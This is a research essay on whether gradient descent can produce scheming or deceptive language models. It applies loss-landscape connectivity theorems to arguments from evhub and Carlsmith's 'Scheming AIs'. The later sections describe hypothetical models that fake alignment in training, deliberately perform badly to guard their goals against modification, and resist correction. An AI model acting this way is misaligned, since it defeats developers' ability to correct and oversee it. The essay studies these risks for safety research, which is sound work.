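Under low path dependence, similar training runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. In one picture evhub offers, a network has so many dimensions that training can reach the whole set of minimal-loss solutions and then settles on the simplest. He argues that this also favours deception, because almost any long-term aim gives a model a reason to perform well in training, and some of these aims are very simple. Deception has the disadvantage of requiring extra reasoning, which takes computation. He leans slightly towards low path dependence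 but expects deceptive models by default whether path dependence is low or high. When asked, he put the probability of deception at about 70% for language models scaled up indefinitely and 90% for reinforcement learning in complex environments, but asked readers not to take these numbers too seriously.

### Connected solutions and path dependence

The theorems on connected sublevel sets show that paths exist between minimal-loss solutions, but they don't show that training can reach every such solution. Training need not follow those paths until it finds the simplest solution.

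The earlier model that fits its data whenever a + b = 2 shows the difference. Its squared error is convex, so every sublevel set is connected, yet gradient descent reached (1, 1) from one starting point and (1.5, 0.5) from another. If the model outputs a − b in some new situation, the output is 0 after the first run and 1 after the second.

Conversely, disconnected solutions can all compute the same function, as on the two-weight loss surface (1 − vw)², where the solutions lie on two separate branches. The path training takes there affects the final weights but not the network's behaviour. We therefore can't infer low path dependence from connectedness, or high path dependence from a lack of it. Training settles on one particular solution in a connected set only if something, such as drift caused by noise, moves it through the set, and this movement needn't lead to the simplest solution.

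### Whether small steps can produce a schemer

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could acquire the long-term goals that scheming requires. The goals might arise for reasons unrelated to scheming. For example, a model trained to solve mathematics problems might care whether they get solved, with no time limit. Or training might create such goals because they lead the model to scheme and therefore to score well.

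According to Carlsmith, the second possibility seems to require a continuous path from the old goal to the new one on which every tiny change improves the reward, because each update depends only on how the reward responds to tiny changes in the parameters. He doubts that such paths are common. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity within the current training episode. Extending its concern slightly beyond the episode gives it no reason to scheme if it still could not escape modification within that time. He compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to the man's synapses would make the distant future his main concern. A model might also need new machinery for planning and for hiding its aims.

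Sceptics of deceptive alignment sometimes put the point in terms of derivatives. A model has reason to scheme only if it has a long-term goal and knows that it is in training. If it has neither, a little more of one alone brings no benefit from scheming, so the gradient doesn't favour either.

But Carlsmith does not rule out that training could create a schemer in this way. He warns that intuitions about what small steps can change are unreliable in such high-dimensional spaces, and mentions that similar intuitions failed when people claimed eyes could not evolve. He also suggests, crediting Richard Ngo, that SGD may work as well as it does because high-dimensional spaces often contain unexpected routes.

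### The argument from wide networks

The theorems seem to turn this suggestion about unexpected routes into a proof:

1. A wide enough network has no bad valleys.
2. Some setting of its parameters pursues the goal in question and has minimal training loss.
3. Therefore, no barrier separates training from that goal.

As it stands, the argument is invalid. Suppose the two-weight network has a second input, so that it outputs v(wx₁ + x₂), and is trained only on the input (1, 0) with target 1. The loss is still (1 − vw)², which has no bad valleys. On the new input (0, 1), the network outputs v, which is positive on one branch of the zero-loss curve and negative on the other. If a positive output makes a robot turn left and a negative one makes it turn right, both habits fit the training data perfectly. But if training starts with positive weights and a loss below 1, every path to the habit of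 turning right reaches a loss of at least 1. The absence of bad valleys guarantees a descent path to some solution, but from this starting point every such path leads to a solution that turns left.

The argument becomes valid if we replace the first premise with the stronger theorem on connected sublevel sets. In a network with one hidden layer of more than N leaky-ReLU neurons, trained with squared error, a path along which the loss never rises connects any starting point to any zero-loss solution. The path leads to zero loss, then passes only through zero-loss settings until it reaches the chosen solution. Under these conditions, no barrier in the training loss separates the network from any goal that is compatible with minimal loss, even if the network currently pursues the opposite goal.

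The second premise needs separate support. A goal governs behaviour in an unlimited range of situations, and a network wide enough to memorize its training data may still be unable to compute the right action in all of them. The N + M argument lets us choose the outputs only on a finite list of new inputs. A schemer also has to do the extra reasoning that deception requires. If that reasoning takes more successive steps of computation than the network has layers, there may be no setting of its weights that produces a schemer, and then connectedness cannot make one reachable.

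### From an open route to a trained network

If both premises hold, the last part of the path runs through the zero-loss set, where the gradient is zero. If the delivery robot has learned to go to the address and makes no errors, a path leads to settings that make it seek out red doors, but gradient descent does not move along it.

The theorems also guarantee less than Carlsmith asks for. He requires a path on which every small step improves the reward, whereas the path they guarantee can have long flat stretches. Even a path on which every step helps would not be enough, because gradient descent follows the steepest slope, which may lead to another solution. The theorems therefore don't answer his objection that SGD may be unable to detect the benefits of scheming.

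A route can also be too slow to matter. Suppose a goal depends on k parts with strengths a₁ to a_k, and they help only in combination, so that the loss is

½(1 − a₁a₂⋯a_k)²

The slope for each part is proportional to the product of the other parts' strengths. If every part starts at the same small strength and gradient descent takes very small steps, we can calculate how long the parts take to reach half their final strength of 1.

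| Number of parts | Time from strength 0.1 | Time from strength 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 98 |
| 4 | 48 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 331 | 333,000 |

With a step size of 0.1, five parts that start at 0.01 need more than three million steps. The loss falls throughout, with no barrier to cross, but training would probably end first, or other improvements would change the network in the meantime.

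The table also suggests that the sceptics' argument about derivatives is weaker than it looks. The argument involves two ingredients, a long-term goal and knowledge of being in training, and learning two ingredients takes only a few times as long as learning one unless both start at exactly zero. A language model's knowledge is unlikely to start there because, as evhub points out, the model has learned many facts about machine learning from its training text. The obstacle is greater if the benefit has a threshold. If a model gains from playing along only when it cares about events at least a year away, extending its concern from a day to a month does not help, however much it knows about its training.

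Training also doesn't need to reach minimal loss, so a goal that is incompatible with minimal loss may survive. *Scheming AIs* uses the word "slack" for the extent to which training tolerates less than the maximum reward. Suppose a model should collect gold coins but has learned to collect round gold things. If one episode in 10,000 contains a round gold object that isn't a coin, and collecting it adds 1 to that episode's loss, the average loss rises by 0.0001. If the developers stop training at a loss of 0.001, the wrong goal can remain. Arguments that consider only goals with minimal loss leave out such cases.

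Finally, no current language model meets the theorems' conditions, so the first premise of the repaired argument is unproven for these models. Any evidence for it has to come from experiments or different theorems.

### Parts that are useless alone

The opposite argument, that training cannot assemble a goal whose parts are useless alone, is also too strong, because a useless part doesn't necessarily raise the loss.

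In the example with k parts, take three parts and start them all at zero, where the loss is ½. Raising the first part to 1, and then the second, leaves the loss at ½ because the product is still zero. Raising the third then lowers the loss steadily to zero. So a path leads from nothing to the finished mechanism without any increase in loss, even though each part is useless alone. Gradient descent never takes the first step, because all three slopes are zero at the starting point. That each part is useless alone shows only that the gradient is missing. Random noise could move the first two parts along the flat stretch, but it could equally well move them back.

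A given route to scheming has a barrier only if some part of scheming lowers performance while the other parts are missing. Long-term goals may be such a part. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares whether a mathematics problem gets solved, even after its five-minute episode ends. Instead of working on the problem, it writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century, and training penalizes it for the lost time. A model whose concern extends a little beyond the episode could therefore do worse than one with no such concern, even if a full schemer would do better than both.

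Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.2. Extending its time horizon first raises the loss to 0.3, and the loss falls to zero once the horizon is long enough for the model to play along. If training can only lengthen the horizon gradually, it has to cross a barrier of 0.1. But a wide network can use idle neurons to go around the barrier, as in Nguyen's proofs. It keeps using the original mechanism while a second copy, not yet connected to the output, acquires the long horizon without changing the loss. The network then gradually shifts its output from the original to the copy. If the penalty is convex in the outputs, the loss after a fraction g of this shift is at most 0.2(1 − g), so it never exceeds 0.2.

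Gradient descent can drive only the second of this route's two stages. While the copy is disconnected, its gradient is zero, so training does not favor a long horizon over any other feature. Once the copy has a long horizon, the loss falls as the network relies on the copy more, and gradient descent can complete the shift. Carlsmith describes a similar possibility, in which a long-term drive might arise as one of many, start to motivate some scheming, and then gain influence because each small increase raises the reward. He finds it easier to see how SGD could respond to the benefit in this case. The difficult question is then how often such drives arise for other reasons.

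### Goals that training no longer changes

The distinction also matters for the fear that a bad goal, once learned, is permanent. In evhub's account, a deceptive model reaches a stable state because it behaves the same way during training whether its final goal is coins, stamps or paperclips. Apart from regularization (terms such as weight decay), no update affects that goal. *The goal guarding hypothesis*, another part of Carlsmith's report, uses the term "crystallization" for the idea that goals stop changing at this point. The model's goal already directs its abilities towards reward about as well as possible, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

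Such a model lies on a flat part of the loss surface. If the theorem on connected sublevel sets applies and the model has zero loss, a path of zero-loss parameter settings connects it to an aligned network. The deceptive goal persists because the loss has zero slope towards the aligned network. Noise or weight decay could therefore still move the goal towards or away from alignment.

Crystallization may also fail for reasons unrelated to the shape of the loss surface. *Scheming AIs* suggests that if goals keep changing and training leaves little slack, they might change a great deal, until they take whatever form earns the most reward. With more slack, the changes might be small. Carlsmith compares this to an animal rights activist who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause. He may become hardened to the animals around him, or even come to enjoy parts of the job, but he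 might still donate his pay.

A model could also try to build a real barrier around its goal. *Scheming AIs* discusses a policy in which a model checks whether it still wants to make paperclips and deliberately performs badly if it does not. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so SGD would avoid it. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to do, at least for models that are not far beyond human ability. The check would have to respond to tiny changes in the goal, because the gradient measures the effects of tiny changes, and SGD might remove the check.

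Where the connectivity theorems hold, this strategy cannot block every path away from a goal. It can make the loss rise in every direction that changes the goal while leaving the check in place. But a zero-loss path to a different goal still exists, for example one that builds a different network in idle neurons and then transfers the output to it. The strategy would still work against gradient descent, which does not search for such paths.

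### The same routes to wanted and unwanted goals

The proofs depend only on a network's outputs on the training examples, so they apply equally to good and bad goals. If they guarantee a route from any starting point to a schemer, they also guarantee one to an honest model with the same outputs on those examples, and to every other network that fits the data.

The theorems therefore should not change anyone's view of which of two such goals is more likely, unless that view depended on a loss barrier. For networks that meet the conditions, the theorems remove the worry that correcting a schemer must first make its performance worse, but also the reassurance that training would have to pass through high loss to reach one. There may be other grounds for either view, such as the number of possible schemers, the extra reasoning that scheming requires, or the effects of particular training data.

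New training data can favour one goal over another, which the theorems cannot do. If the delivery robot's training includes a route that ends at a blue door, a robot that seeks out red doors makes an error on that route, so the loss now differs between the two goals. For a wide enough network, the theorem guarantees a descent path to settings that also fit the new example. But the new example does not single out the goal of going to the address, because a robot that goes to red or blue doors would fit the data equally well.

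A deceptive model poses a harder problem because it behaves correctly whenever it believes it is in training. evhub suggests that developers could sometimes catch such a model by making it think it can safely misbehave. If they then train it not to, it could become honest or merely more cautious about when to misbehave. Both outcomes remove the error, but he expects caution because it requires a smaller change. Connectedness guarantees a route to either outcome, so we can't use it to check his prediction.

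### Likelihood, order and speed

The claims that remain after this examination are about which goals training is likely to produce, and in what order and how quickly a model acquires its abilities and aims. Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* discusses one such claim. Suppose that by the time a model understands its training, pursuing its goal earns less than the maximum reward. Training will then tend to change the goal to the nearest one that earns full reward, where "nearest" means whatever modification SGD would in fact make. The worry is that this will be a schemer's goal, because so many different long-term goals can motivate scheming.

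Carlsmith illustrates this with restaurants. If there are ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest one is probably Chinese. If all 110 locations were independent and drawn from the same distribution, the probability would be 100/110, or about 91%. But Carlsmith notes that the inference weakens if the Chinese restaurants are all in one neighbourhood. Schemers' goals may be clustered in this way, since a model that cares only about the current episode would have to extend its time horizon to reach any of them. If that step is difficult, all of those goals are far away.

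Other goals have an advantage because earlier training has already pushed the model towards them. A model that collects round gold things in each episode is close to one that collects gold coins in each episode. Carlsmith thinks this advantage may be larger if the model's goal is a tangle of habits rather than a separate component that training can replace. Habits that focus on the current episode would all have to change before the model could pursue a distant aim. He considers the small steps of SGD a fairly strong objection to the argument about the nearest goal, but not one to rely on. That argument still leaves him more worried about schemers.

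The connectivity theorems do not show which goal is nearest in Carlsmith's sense, because they do not limit how long the connecting paths can be. To estimate which goal is nearest, researchers would need to know which changes to a partly trained model reduce its loss most steeply. That depends on the model's existing features, its training data and its optimizer.

The order of events matters because the same training example can have different effects at different times. Carlsmith gives the case of a model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time. Before it understands that it is in training, developers can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later. It chooses the later coins, and training corrects it. Once it understands that it is in training, it may choose the coins now to protect its goal, so the example no longer corrects it. Sceptics of deceptive alignment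 also rely on order, since they expect pretrained models to understand what developers want well before the models have long-term goals, which would leave time for training to attach the models' goals to that understanding.

Researchers can test such claims without knowing the shape of the whole loss surface. They can train many copies with different random seeds and compare their behaviour in situations where the possible goals would lead to different actions. They can save copies during training and check whether a goal visible halfway through predicts the final one. They can also push a partly trained copy towards a different goal and see whether further training reverses the change. These behavioural tests would work less well on a model that recognizes them, so evhub considers tools for examining a model's internal workings the most important thing still missing. He wants to use them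 early in training, before a model has any reason to hide its aims, and to apply them to the training updates as well as the finished network.
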